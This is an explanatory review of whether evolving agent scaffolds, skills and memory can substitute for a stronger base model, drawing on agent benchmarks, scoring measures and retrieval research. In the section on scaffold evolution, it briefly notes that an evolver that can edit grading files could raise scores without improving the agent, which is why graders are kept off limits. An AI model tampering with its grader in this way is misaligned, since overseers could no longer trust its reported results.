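# Can agent scaffolding and persistent memory substitute for a stronger base model? Evidence from agent benchmarks

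## What an agent is made of, and how its procedures and memory evolve

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act. The software gives the model a task, runs the commands the model writes, shows it the results and keeps some record of what happened. Agents repair bugs in code repositories, operate computers from the command line and navigate websites.

Builders can improve such an agent by training its model further, swapping in a stronger model, or leaving the model alone and changing the software. Engineers used to do the software work by reading logs and rewriting prompts by hand. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly given that job to language models, so that an agent's instructions, notes and, more recently, program code change with experience while the model stays the same. Some of these researchers report that a weaker model with enough of this experience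 matches a stronger model with none.

### The model and what surrounds it

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, write an agent as a pair:

A = (f, H)

Here f is the language model itself, called the base model or backbone. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, are held fixed. H is the scaffold, which covers everything else: prompts, tools, memory, checks and control code. Many papers call it a "harness".

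Definitions of H vary slightly. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides it by function into four parts. The first manages context by deciding what text the model sees at each step, and by shortening or dropping old material so that a long task does not overflow the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The second controls the run by limiting the number of turns, breaking repetitive loops and passing subtasks to other agents. The third, the action interface, turns the model's output into shell commands, file edits or mouse clicks, and trims the results. The fourth verifies the work. When the model signals that it is finished, this code runs tests or other checks and sends any failure back for repair.

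Lin and colleagues instead sort the same material by folder, into prompts, skills, memory and tools. The two divisions do not line up, and it matters where a piece of advice is stored. "Run the tests before you stop" can be a sentence in a prompt, a step in a written procedure, or a few lines of code that refuse to end the task until the tests have run. The prompt and the written procedure work only if the model follows them, whereas the code enforces the rule regardless.

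The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) separates short-term memory, which holds what has happened in the current task, from long-term memory, which lasts across sessions. Persistent memory here means text or files that an agent writes during one task or episode and can read in later steps, tasks or sessions. A skill is a written, reusable procedure that an agent can load when a task calls for it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form as a folder with one required file of plain-language instructions, called SKILL.md, and optional scripts, templates and worked examples. According to *SkillBuffBench* (2026), every major agent scaffold now has built-in support for such folders. A skill has an effect only if the scaffold finds it and gives its instructions to the model.

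### One turn of the loop

Jiang and colleagues simplify the interaction to x → a → y. The model takes a task x and produces an action a, which the tools carry out to return a result y. A long task consists of many such steps in sequence.

Terminus 2, the reference agent for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, is one of the simplest agents. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes it as a loop of reasoning and acting, in which each action sends keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open throughout. Suppose the task is to compile an old program. The scaffold builds a prompt from the task description, the history so far and the current screen contents. The model replies with some reasoning and a command, perhaps one that lists files. The scaffold types the command into the terminal, waits, adds the new output to the history and calls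 the model again. The loop repeats until the model declares the task complete or runs out of turns. The benchmark's tests then check whether the task was done.

The model has no direct access to the machine and retains nothing between calls. At step 40, its only information about what happened at step 3 is the text that the scaffold has kept. Implementation details such as how much output to show, what to cut, and when to accept that a task is over can therefore change which tasks the agent solves. The full record of prompts, actions and results is called a trajectory, and everything described below is built from trajectories.

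### How a scaffold evolves

In scaffold evolution, a model called the evolver reads records of past attempts and automatically revises H, leaving the weights of f unchanged. The evolver can be the same model that solves the tasks or a different one.

Lin and colleagues lay the procedure out step by step. The agent starts with a scaffold H₀. At step t it attempts a batch of tasks using the scaffold left over from the step before, Hₜ₋₁. The system stores the evidence from that batch, Dₜ, which consists of each task, its trajectory and the final output. In their experiments the scores and the grader's comments go in as well. The evolver e then proposes a change, and the system applies it:

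ΔHₜ = e(Hₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

Hₜ = Apply(Hₜ₋₁, ΔHₜ)

The next batch begins with Hₜ, and the loop repeats for a set number of steps.

The evolver is a language model with a command line and a list of folders it may edit. Lin and colleagues gave every evolver the same standing instructions, which were to write short, reusable updates rather than patches for single tasks. On two of their three benchmarks, the evolver could edit only the skills folder. On the third, MCP-Atlas, where an agent has to combine calls to real online tools, it could also rewrite the system prompt and add entries to memory. The tool code and the grading files were off limits on all three benchmarks, because an evolver that can edit the grader can raise the score without improving the agent. Shah and Kathrotia want the grading scripts kept in read-only storage outside the agent's working environment.

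Lin and colleagues score each task under the scaffold as it was when the agent attempted it, and only afterwards pass the record to the evolver. Lessons drawn from a task therefore cannot raise the score for that task.

Other versions of the loop test a proposed change before keeping it. In Shah and Kathrotia's framework, a candidate scaffold must first run without breaking, then do no worse than the original on a separate set of tasks. They frame the search as a constrained optimisation that maximises the expected rate of solved tasks over scaffolds H, subject to passing both tests and staying within a cap on tokens per task. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers bill by the token.

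They also ask the loop to diagnose before it edits, because a single failed attempt can mix accidents with real defects. If the model's reasoning identifies the right file and the right fix, but the edit tool rejects the format, the scaffold is at fault. If every tool call works, nothing has dropped out of the context, and repeated attempts still all fail on the substance, the model lacks the necessary knowledge, and on this account editing the scaffold H would be wasted effort. Whether improving H can substitute for a stronger model f depends largely on how many failures are of each kind.

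### One failure, followed through

The flink-query task from the benchmark SkillsBench is a small example of the loop. The agent has to write a query over a stream of job events in Flink, a widely used system for processing such streams. Some events mark a job as submitted, and others mark it as finished. Lin and colleagues gave the task to Claude Opus 4.6. Without an evolved skill, the model left out the step that filters the FINISH events. Its query ran but gave wrong results, and the attempt scored 0.67, short of a pass.

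Lin and colleagues then gave the same model the same task with an evolved skill in its context from the first turn. The skill prescribes five steps: filter the SUBMIT events, filter the FINISH events, count each submission separately, output the job's identifier with its count, and group events into sessions using a ten-minute window. The model followed these steps, included the missing filter and scored 1.0. They tested two versions of the skill, one written by Opus 4.6 and one by Qwen3.5-9B, a far smaller open model. The versions differed in wording and some implementation details but listed the same steps and had the same effect.

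The comparison clearly shows that a written rule can fix an omission. It is weaker evidence that learning carries over from one task to another, because both runs were of the same task and the skill fits that task very closely.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives a better example of reuse, with agents that shop and search on simulated websites. One task asks for the date of the user's first purchase. An agent without memory opened the account page, looked only at the "Recent Orders" table and wrongly gave the date of the most recent purchase. An agent with notes from earlier tasks recalled a hint about exploring the full history, went through all the orders and found the earliest. In another case, a remembered hint about filtering by category cut the number of steps needed to buy a well-reviewed pair of men's shoes from 29 to 10. The researchers picked these cases to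 illustrate the method, so they show how a lesson from one task can help with another, but not how often it does.

### Notes, skills and code

An agent can evolve by accumulating notes and lessons, by building a library of skills, or through changes to its scaffold's code.

ReasoningBank, the system in the shopping examples, evolves notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. When a new task arrives, the system finds the most similar past task and inserts its notes into the model's instructions. Afterwards, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and another model call writes new notes from it. The system adds these to its store without merging or deleting anything. It learns from failures as well as successes, since a failed attempt can yield a warning. The judge never sees the right answer. Ouyang and colleagues found that it was correct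 72.7% of the time on one set of shopping tasks. When they simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the agent's results barely changed. That is reassuring for agents meant to learn on the job, where correct answers are usually unavailable.

*Memento-Skills* (2026) evolves a library of skills, starting with elementary ones such as searching the web and using a terminal. For each task, a router picks a skill, the model carries it out, and a judge compares the result with a reference answer. After a failure, the system reads the whole trajectory and attributes the failure to a single skill. A rewriter then edits that skill's files, for instance by adding a safeguard or an alternative strategy. If the skill's success rate has fallen below a threshold, the system writes a new skill instead. It restores the old version if a change fails an automatically generated test. The feedback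 is richer than in ReasoningBank because the judge has the correct answer, and any comparison between the two kinds of system has to account for that.

Evolving the code is the most ambitious of these, and *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. Its evolver is Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent works in a folder that holds the source code, scores and complete trajectories of every scaffold tried so far. It searches those files, infers what went wrong and writes a new scaffold as a Python program. The system then tests the program and adds the results to the folder. A typical run evaluates about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds.

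The raw records are essential. In a text-classification experiment, Lee and colleagues gave the evolver only the scores and code of earlier attempts, and the median scaffold it produced reached 34.6% accuracy. Adding summaries written by a language model raised that to 34.9%. With the full trajectories it was 50.0%, so the summaries must have left out information that the evolver used.

In their logged run on Terminal-Bench, for example, the first two candidates fixed plausible bugs but scored 58.9% and 57.8%, below the starting scaffold's 64.4%. Both had also added prompt text about cleaning up. In the third round, the evolver concluded that this text made the agent delete things it still needed, and removing it recovered most of the loss. Three more attempts to repair the control logic failed. The seventh candidate, the best of the run, left the existing machinery alone and added a command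 that runs before the model's first turn. The command lists the files, programming languages and package managers on the machine, and the scaffold pastes the list into the prompt. Agents usually spend two to four turns finding this out. The addition took about 80 lines of code, and the final scaffold did better than the hand-built one it grew from on 7 of the 89 tasks.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they searched on the same 89 tasks they used for the final score. They say the benchmark is too small and expensive to split, and they checked the code for answers to particular tasks. The hypothesis-tree study that used Terminus 2 did split the benchmark, searching on 36 tasks and holding out 53 for testing. Without held-out tasks, a reader cannot tell how much of a gain comes from a better scaffold and how much from a good fit to those 89 tasks.

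Notes, skills and code can overlap. In Zhang, Long and colleagues' *MemSkill* (2026), the skills that evolve are procedures for writing notes to memory. The system begins with four (insert, update, delete and skip), and a language model periodically studies the cases where memory failed and revises the set. *MemSkill* only partly keeps weights fixed, because it trains a small neural network to choose among the procedures but does not train the language model.

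### From Reflexion to whole scaffolds

Agents were already saving notes and reusable skills in the first half of 2023, before the current systems existed. In *Reflexion*, an agent turned the feedback from a failed attempt into a short written summary, which was given to the model on the next attempt. This raised the success rate on a set of simulated household tasks by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds. In *Voyager*, an agent playing Minecraft saved working behaviours as executable code and could use the resulting library on unfamiliar tasks in a new world.

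*SWE-bench* (2023) collected 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from the code-hosting site GitHub, and the best model at the time, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of them. The next advance came in 2024, when people built scaffolds by hand specifically for this work. *Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of Thoughts?* (2024) names two from that spring: SWE-agent, which gave the model an interface designed for its use, and MAGIS, which split the job among several agents with separate roles. Shah and Kathrotia count hand-built scaffolds as the first of three generations. In the second, software tuned the prompts and workflow automatically but left the rest of the scaffold fixed. In the third, which mostly dates from 2026, the running code can be revised too.

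Lee and colleagues think that this last step became practical only around early 2026, once coding agents were good enough to do the revising. If so, the evolution of code has depended on strong base models. Their own experiments give this limited support, since the stronger Opus 4.6 wrote the improved scaffold for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. By August 2026 this work had its own benchmark, *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which measures how well a model can improve another agent's scaffold when the scaffold is the only thing it may edit.

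### What the benchmarks ask of an agent

Most of the evidence on scaffolds and models comes from a handful of test suites, and four come up constantly.

- SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a Python project and the text of a real bug report, and asks for a patch that passes tests the agent cannot see. It has 500 tasks.
- Terminal-Bench asks the agent to finish a whole job at the command line, such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a system. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks.
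- SkillsBench asks for specialist work in eight domains, from natural science to office work, and compares the same agent with and without written skills. It has 87 tasks, most of which would take a human specialist between one and four hours.
- ARC-AGI-3 puts the agent into an unfamiliar turn-based game with no instructions and no stated goal, and scores how few moves it needs compared with people.

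Some details of the benchmarks affect how far their scores can be trusted or compared. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) recounts that OpenAI and the SWE-bench team created SWE-bench Verified to remove vague descriptions and overly specific tests from the original benchmark. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each Terminal-Bench task comes with an instruction, an isolated software environment, a set of tests and a reference solution, so the grading is mechanical. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared the current 87 SkillsBench tasks with an earlier set of 86 and found 79 in common, some of which have since changed, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts only moves that affect the game. It does not count reasoning, tool calls or retries inside the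 agent, so a scaffold can do a great deal of work between moves without lowering its score.

The usual measure on the first three is pass@1, the share of tasks solved when one attempt per task counts. Papers sometimes also report more generous figures. Ouyang and colleagues ran a version of their agent that makes five attempts at each shopping task and learns from comparing them. It solved 53.0% of tasks when one of the five attempts was chosen at random (pass@1), 55.1% when a language model picked the best attempt, and 62.1% when any successful attempt counted. All three figures describe the same system on the same tasks, so comparing methods on different measures could make a difference in scoring look like a difference between the methods. Extra attempts are also an alternative to evolving the agent, since a budget used for learning from failures could be used for trying again instead.

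Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench in 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 74.2% of SWE-bench Verified in 2026, using the unevolved scaffold that Lin and colleagues started from. The model, the scaffold and the task set all changed between the two results, so the rise in scores does not show how much the model and the scaffold each contributed.

According to Jiang and colleagues, training the model is expensive but can improve almost anything the agent does. Adapting what surrounds the model costs less, but the fixed model's abilities limit how much it can help. That limit can be tested by comparing a weaker base model whose scaffold evolves with a stronger base model, to see whether changing H improves performance as much as changing f.

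## What it would mean for a scaffold to replace a stronger model

Papers that make this comparison often report that a small model with an evolved scaffold "matches" a large one. "Matches" can refer to at least four claims, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

### Four claims behind one word

Let f_w be the weaker model and f_s the stronger one, and let H₀ be a plain scaffold and H₁ an improved one. P(f, H) is the share of tasks that model f solves with scaffold H.

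The easiest claim to establish is an equal score in a one-sided comparison, where the weaker model gets the improved scaffold and the stronger model does not:

P(f_w, H₁) ≥ P(f_s, H₀)

This matters to a team that already runs the stronger model on a plain scaffold, is content with the results, and wants the same results from a smaller model. The team doesn't care how well the stronger model could do with a better scaffold.

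A team that will build the scaffold anyway and has yet to choose a model needs a two-sided comparison, in which both models get the improved scaffold:

P(f_w, H₁) ≥ P(f_s, H₁)

This is usually much harder to satisfy, because the stronger model tends to improve too. The comparison may also be unfair, since an evolver that has read only the weaker model's failures may write advice that doesn't help the stronger model. A careful study might therefore let each model evolve its own scaffold.

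Whoever sets the budget needs to know whether a weaker model with a scaffold can match a stronger model's score at the same total cost, which includes the cost of evolving the scaffold and the cost of each later run.

The last claim is that the weaker model would match the stronger one even with its memory removed. This matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the agent with work its notes do not cover, or to ship the model without them. If the weights stay fixed, the claim fails by definition, because f_w without H₁ is exactly the model it was before. Only further training could move the skill into the model, and even that has limits. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) studied "student" models that had to do without a scaffold what their teachers did with one. Students of the same size stayed below their teachers, while larger students,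 longer written reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper's theoretical explanation is that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory (NL ⊄ TC⁰) holds, a scaffold that carries out a search can solve problems that a student limited to short reasoning cannot represent.

A scaffold can greatly raise an agent's benchmark score while the underlying model stays the same. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (August 2026), Qian, Zhao and colleagues had stronger models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini on four benchmarks about what characters in a story believe or want. The stronger models saw 5% of the questions. On the full set of 3,900, the best scaffold raised average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91. Qian and colleagues attribute most of the gain to ordinary code that took over reasoning the model did unreliably, to routing by question type, and to strict control of the answer format.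 On one benchmark, the best scaffolds reduced the questions to rules. Such code would probably help little with questions in a new format, but that doesn't matter to someone who has to answer thousands of questions of these four types.

### Gap closure

Studies that fall short of a match often report how far the weaker model got. Gap closure is its gain from the scaffold divided by the distance between the two models without it:

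gap closure = [P(f_w, H₁) − P(f_w, H₀)] / [P(f_s, H₀) − P(f_w, H₀)]

In an invented example, an improved scaffold lifts the weaker model from 50% to 65% and the stronger one from 80% to 90%. The weaker model's 15-point gain is half of the original 30-point gap, so gap closure is 50%. A gap closure of 100% would mean that the weaker model with the improved scaffold had matched the stronger model's plain score of 80%.

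The formula counts the improved scaffold's gain only for the weaker model, so it leaves out the stronger model's 90%. When both models use the improved scaffold, the weaker one trails by 25 points, down from 30 with the original scaffold. A scaffold that "closed half the gap" has therefore narrowed the gap between equally equipped agents by a sixth.

The ratio is also unreliable when the models' starting scores are close. If the stronger model had started at 53%, the same 15-point gain would have closed 500% of the gap, and changing either starting score by a point or two would have greatly changed that figure. The ratio is hard to interpret without the raw scores.

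### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two goods substitutes when having more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements when it makes the other more valuable. In this sense, a scaffold is a substitute for model strength if it adds less to the stronger model than to the weaker one, and a complement if it adds more. Even a scaffold that is a substitute can leave the weaker model well behind the stronger one, as the 25 points above show.

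Whether the scaffold in the example looks like a substitute or a complement depends on how gains are measured. In percentage points, the weaker model gains 15 and the stronger one 10, so the scaffold looks like a substitute. Gains can also be measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, ln(p / (1 − p)). On that scale, the weaker model rises from 0 to 0.62, while the stronger one gains more, 0.81, by rising from 1.39 to 2.20, so the scaffold looks like a complement.

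| Scale | Weaker model (50% to 65%) | Stronger model (80% to 90%) | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 15 | 10 | Weaker |
| Gain relative to starting score | 30% | 12.5% | Weaker |
| Share of failures removed | 30% | 50% | Stronger |
| Log-odds | 0.62 | 0.81 | Stronger |

Each of these is reasonable. A firm that earns money for each solved task should count points. For someone who has to clean up after every failure, halving the failures is worth more than cutting them by 30%.

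For the question of what the scaffold does to an agent's ability, there is a fair case for log-odds. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale by assuming that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b sets how steep the curve is, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. On this account the log-odds are α_b (C_m − D_b), so equal gains in capability add equal amounts to the log-odds. The same gain adds fewer percentage points near either end of the curve, where it flattens. Adding 0.62 to the log-odds raises a score of 50% to 65%, but raises 80% only to 88% and 95% only to 97%.

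Because of this ceiling effect, a scaffold that gives every model the same underlying boost will look like a substitute when gains are measured in percentage points and the stronger model starts near the top of the scale. If the weaker model can barely do the tasks, the scaffold will instead look like a complement, because the same boost raises a model at 5% to only 9%.

A benchmark's real ceiling is often below 100%. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older knowledge test, are faulty, which makes scores much above 93% next to impossible without cheating. If the invented benchmark had a ceiling of 93% and the odds were calculated relative to that ceiling, the stronger model's gain would be 1.58 and the weaker one's 0.69. Guessing similarly raises the floor above 0%, since random answers on a four-option test score 25% on average.

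Log-odds are not a neutral scale either. Ho and colleagues chose a single number for capability largely for simplicity, and some models do not fit. Claude models, for example, beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified. Four scores are far too few to check the shape of the curve. The safest findings hold in both percentage points and log-odds. For example, if both models start above 50%, and the stronger one starts higher and gains more percentage points, it must also gain more in log-odds.

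Published results conflict on whether scaffolds help weaker or stronger models more. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled comparison on questions for general-purpose assistants, the most capable Anthropic model gained most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions. A ceiling effect cannot explain this result, because it would have limited the strongest model's gain. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) finds several studies with larger relative gains for weaker models, but treats the pattern as a hypothesis because the studies differ in scaffold, context budget and definition of gain. Relative gains also favour weaker models because the same absolute improvement is a larger percentage of a lower starting score.

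### Converting a gain into training compute

A gain of ten points on one benchmark has no obvious equivalent on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common currency, the compute-equivalent gain. Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, and the measure takes four steps:

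1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach that higher performance without the enhancement.
4. Divide, to get C′/C.

The survey covers five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that organise several model calls), ways of choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for further training. Further training and some of the tool methods change the model's weights, so only part of the survey concerns scaffolds in the sense used here. Most of the enhancements improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would.

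These figures date from December 2023 and describe models such as GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4, so they are not a guide to current agents. Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments of their own, relying instead on scores from other papers. They often settled for a lower bound on the gain. If a small model with the enhancement beats a larger one without it, the gain is at least the ratio of their training compute. Their main agent example is LATS, which searches a tree of possible actions. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, LATS with GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with basic prompting. Outside guesses put GPT-4's training compute at ten times GPT-3.5's, which implies a gain above 10, but LATS also multiplied the running cost by roughly 80. On a question-answering benchmark, they estimated a gain of about 400 for the same agent by extending a line through two data points, and they call that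 estimate very uncertain.

The comparison with GPT-4 gives the enhancement only to the weaker model. The measure has the same limitation, because C′ always refers to a model without the enhancement. A gain of 10 for LATS therefore doesn't show how GPT-4 would have done with LATS. Davidson and colleagues observe that larger models often benefit more from such enhancements, which would make enhancements and model size complements.

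They acknowledged other weaknesses. Two of their 13 estimates compare models from different families. A huge value, such as the fitted estimate of 1,200,000 for one mathematics test, can mean that extra training barely helps on that benchmark rather than that the enhancement is powerful. For agents, the ratio can be meaningless, because a bare language model cannot browse a website or run a program at any level of compute. They addressed this by comparing one agent design with another. In the notation above, that means starting from a plain but working scaffold H₀, such as Terminus 2, rather than no scaffold.

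Later research has mostly applied the measure to training methods. Eli and Joel tried to project the gains forward in a direct follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, but they warn that it contains a lot of guesswork. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gain from training a model to reason at length before answering. Its *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts the gain at a factor of about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. For the Claude models, about half of the effect came from the training and half from letting the model think longer.

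Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced the single factor with a function of compute, f(C). They trained small language models of two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer that nearly all current models use. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute to reach. They also found that gains from separate improvements do not multiply. Based on their individual effects, one set of improvements should have been worth 21.7 times the compute, but together they were worth 7.9 times.

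Those numbers can't be assumed to hold for scaffolds, but both lessons probably apply. A scaffold that gives a tenfold gain on a small model may give a much smaller or much larger gain on a large one, and the separate gains from memory, skills and automatic checks may not multiply when combined.

### A larger model or a newer one

The measure works best when the two models differ only in compute. PaLM, a family of models Google trained in several sizes on the same data, came close, although Davidson and colleagues note that the largest was trained too little for its size, which inflated their estimates. Today's pairs differ in much more than compute.

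Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes a newer model that took less compute to train than its predecessor. If a scaffold raised GPT-4.5 to GPT-5's score on some benchmark, measuring the gain as the ratio of GPT-5's training compute to GPT-4.5's would give a factor below 1, which would wrongly suggest that the scaffold had lowered performance.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and researchers track its progress by the loss, a measure of prediction error. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems, writing code and so on. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the loss does not reflect this later stage. In Kaplan's figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability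 index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149.

A newer model may have a better base, a better second stage of training, or both, so it is not necessarily the old base with more reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

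Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes much of the recent improvement to cleaner and synthetic data and to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Its best estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold annual fall. At a tenfold rate, a scaffold equivalent to five times the training compute would match the gain from waiting a little over eight months for better models. That wait would be more than two years at the low end of Epoch's interval and about five months at the high end. The conversion is therefore only a rough guide, and it treats a gain on one benchmark as if it were a general one.

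So it matters which stronger model a study chooses. A larger model of the same family has more parameters and usually more training compute, with roughly the same data and methods, so a scaffold that matches it has made up for size on those tasks. A newer model may have learned different things. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks could teach it to run the tests before stopping, which is the kind of habit that evolved notes supply, whereas a larger model of the same family might know more about an obscure programming library. If so, the same notes could make up for the newer model's advantage but do little about the larger model's. A study could test this by comparing one weaker model, with the notes, against both. Comparing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 changes size and generation together, so it cannot show which difference the scaffold made up for.

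## The argument that written experience can stand in for a larger model

A language model brings to each task whatever it learned in training, and a larger model usually brings more. The argument for substitution is that a smaller model could read much of the difference from a file. It rests on four premises:

1. Many agent failures come from missing information or a missing procedure, not from weak reasoning.
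2. A person or a model can write down what is missing after looking at past attempts.
3. The agent will find the right note when it needs it.
4. The model will act on the note.

A note fixes a failed task only if all four conditions hold for it. If each condition held independently for 80% of failures, notes would fix only 41% of them.

### Missing information or weak reasoning

The flink-query task fits the first premise well, because Claude Opus 4.6 could write the missing filter and did so once a skill listed the step.

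Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, looked for the same thing on a larger scale, with fairly small models operating phone apps. One model, the producer, attempted a set of tasks, and a program extracted short procedures from its attempts. Another model, the consumer, read those procedures while attempting new tasks. For each family of tasks, they measured how much the producer could solve that the consumer could not, which they call the information gap. The procedures raised the consumer's success rate by 0.2 percentage points where the gap was smallest and by 11.3 points where it was largest. With the gap held fixed, the producer's overall ability hardly mattered.

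The term "information gap" may not describe the producer's whole advantage. A producer may solve more tasks because it knows the app, but also because it reads screens or plans better. The gains show only that text can transfer some of that advantage.

An agent can also have the right information and still fail. In *Externalise the Memory*, Tu (2026) gave a simulated robot arm lessons from its earlier attempts. On the harder of two reaching tasks, nine attempts that had failed without the lessons succeeded with them. In those nine, the arm started an average of 13.9 cm from its target, compared with 21.6 cm in the attempts that failed either way. The system retrieved lessons only once, at the start, so they could correct the first move but not the later ones. Nine cases are few, and Tu treats the pattern as exploratory, but it illustrates the objection that advice about how to begin a task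 helps little if the agent can't do the rest.

The boundary between the two kinds of failure can also shift. If someone writes down the reasoning needed to solve a hard problem, the next agent to meet that problem may only have to read it.

### From stored facts to stored reasoning

*Generalization through Memorization* (2019) showed that, for facts, text outside a model can substitute for parameters inside it. A language model looked up similar passages in a store of its training text as it predicted each word. This improved its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 1.9. Training another model to memorise the same text and blending in its predictions improved perplexity by only 0.1.

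Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, did this at a much larger scale. They reasoned that size helps a model both because a larger model does more computation and because it memorises more of its training data. They designed their system, RETRO, to supply the memorised part separately. It split text into chunks of 64 tokens, searched a database of up to two trillion tokens for similar chunks, and fed the matches and their continuations into the network as it predicted the next chunk. RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 on the Pile, a large collection of text, with 25 times fewer parameters.

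RETRO is the best-known precedent for substitution, but it differs from an agent reading notes. Borgeaud and colleagues mostly trained the model from scratch to use its database, whereas an agent's base model stays fixed. They also measured text prediction, and found that part of the gain from the database came from copying near-identical passages. The gain was roughly constant from 150 million to 7 billion parameters, so a larger model given the same database would still have done better.

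In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) gave ordinary models retrieved passages in their prompts. On two sets of factual questions, Llama-2 7B with retrieval beat both Llama-2 13B and the more capable Llama-3 8B without it. On MMLU and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, retrieval never made the smaller model outperform the larger one. Shao and colleagues suspect that these tests depend more on reasoning, but say their datastore may also have lacked the relevant medical and academic texts. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024) tested the 2019 method on 22 datasets and similarly found that it helped on tasks that depend on memory but struggled on those that depend on reasoning. Many of the method's correct answers came from accidental associations.

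Later results have weakened that conclusion. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025), a better store and a more exact search brought gains of 33% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 19% on MATH, a set of competition problems. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) changed what the store contains, breaking existing step-by-step solutions into 32 million pairs, each with a small question and a routine for answering it. Models that retrieved these routines while reasoning did better on six mathematics, science and coding benchmarks than models that used the same compute for extra reasoning without them.

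Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, stored the reasoning that an older Gemini model had written while solving problems, then let other models retrieve it. On recent papers from AIME, an American mathematics competition, retrieval raised the score of Gemini-2.5-Flash by 56.3%, that of GPT-OSS-120B by 8.6% and that of GPT-5 by 7.6%. These are relative gains, so they do not establish that the weakest model benefited most. But even GPT-5 improved with an older model's reasoning, which suggests that stored text can supply more than facts.

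So the second premise extends to reasoning at least sometimes, provided the store holds worked reasoning and not just documents. But some experience is hard to put into words. When Wu and colleagues gave their phone agents notes on where buttons and fields sit on a screen, success rose by 1.8 points. Training the models on the same items, with screenshots, raised it by 6.7 points.

### Combinations that nobody has stored

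Every memory store is finite, and an agent will eventually meet a combination of things it has only seen separately. In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) proved a theorem about how much an agent must store to handle such combinations.

Suppose a field has k basic concepts, and a rule gives the correct result for any two of them together. In medicine, the concepts might be drugs and conditions, and the results their interactions. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The agent has stored the results for n of them, and its model's weights are frozen. The theorem assumes that on a pair outside the store the model is right with probability at most a, even after it has read retrieved examples and reasoned about them. To answer a share 1 − d of all pairs correctly, where a is below that target, the agent must store at least

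n = [(1 − d − a) / (1 − a)] × k(k − 1)/2

pairs. The proof is a matter of counting. The agent gets every stored pair right and at most a share a of the others, so its overall accuracy is at most n/N + (1 − n/N)a. Requiring this to reach 1 − d and solving for n gives the formula.

With 20 concepts there are 190 pairs, and a 90% target means 171 correct answers. If the model gets half of the unseen pairs right (a = 0.5), the agent must store 152 pairs, because the model gets 19 of the other 38 right. If a = 0.8, the agent must store 95. Once a reaches 0.9, the model meets the target without any stored answers.

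The theorem also covers training. If the rule is simple enough, a suitable learner can pick it up from a number of examples that depends on the rule's complexity and the target accuracy, not directly on the number of concepts. The number of pairs to store grows with the square of k, so for a large field with a simple rule, training could need far fewer examples than there are pairs to store.

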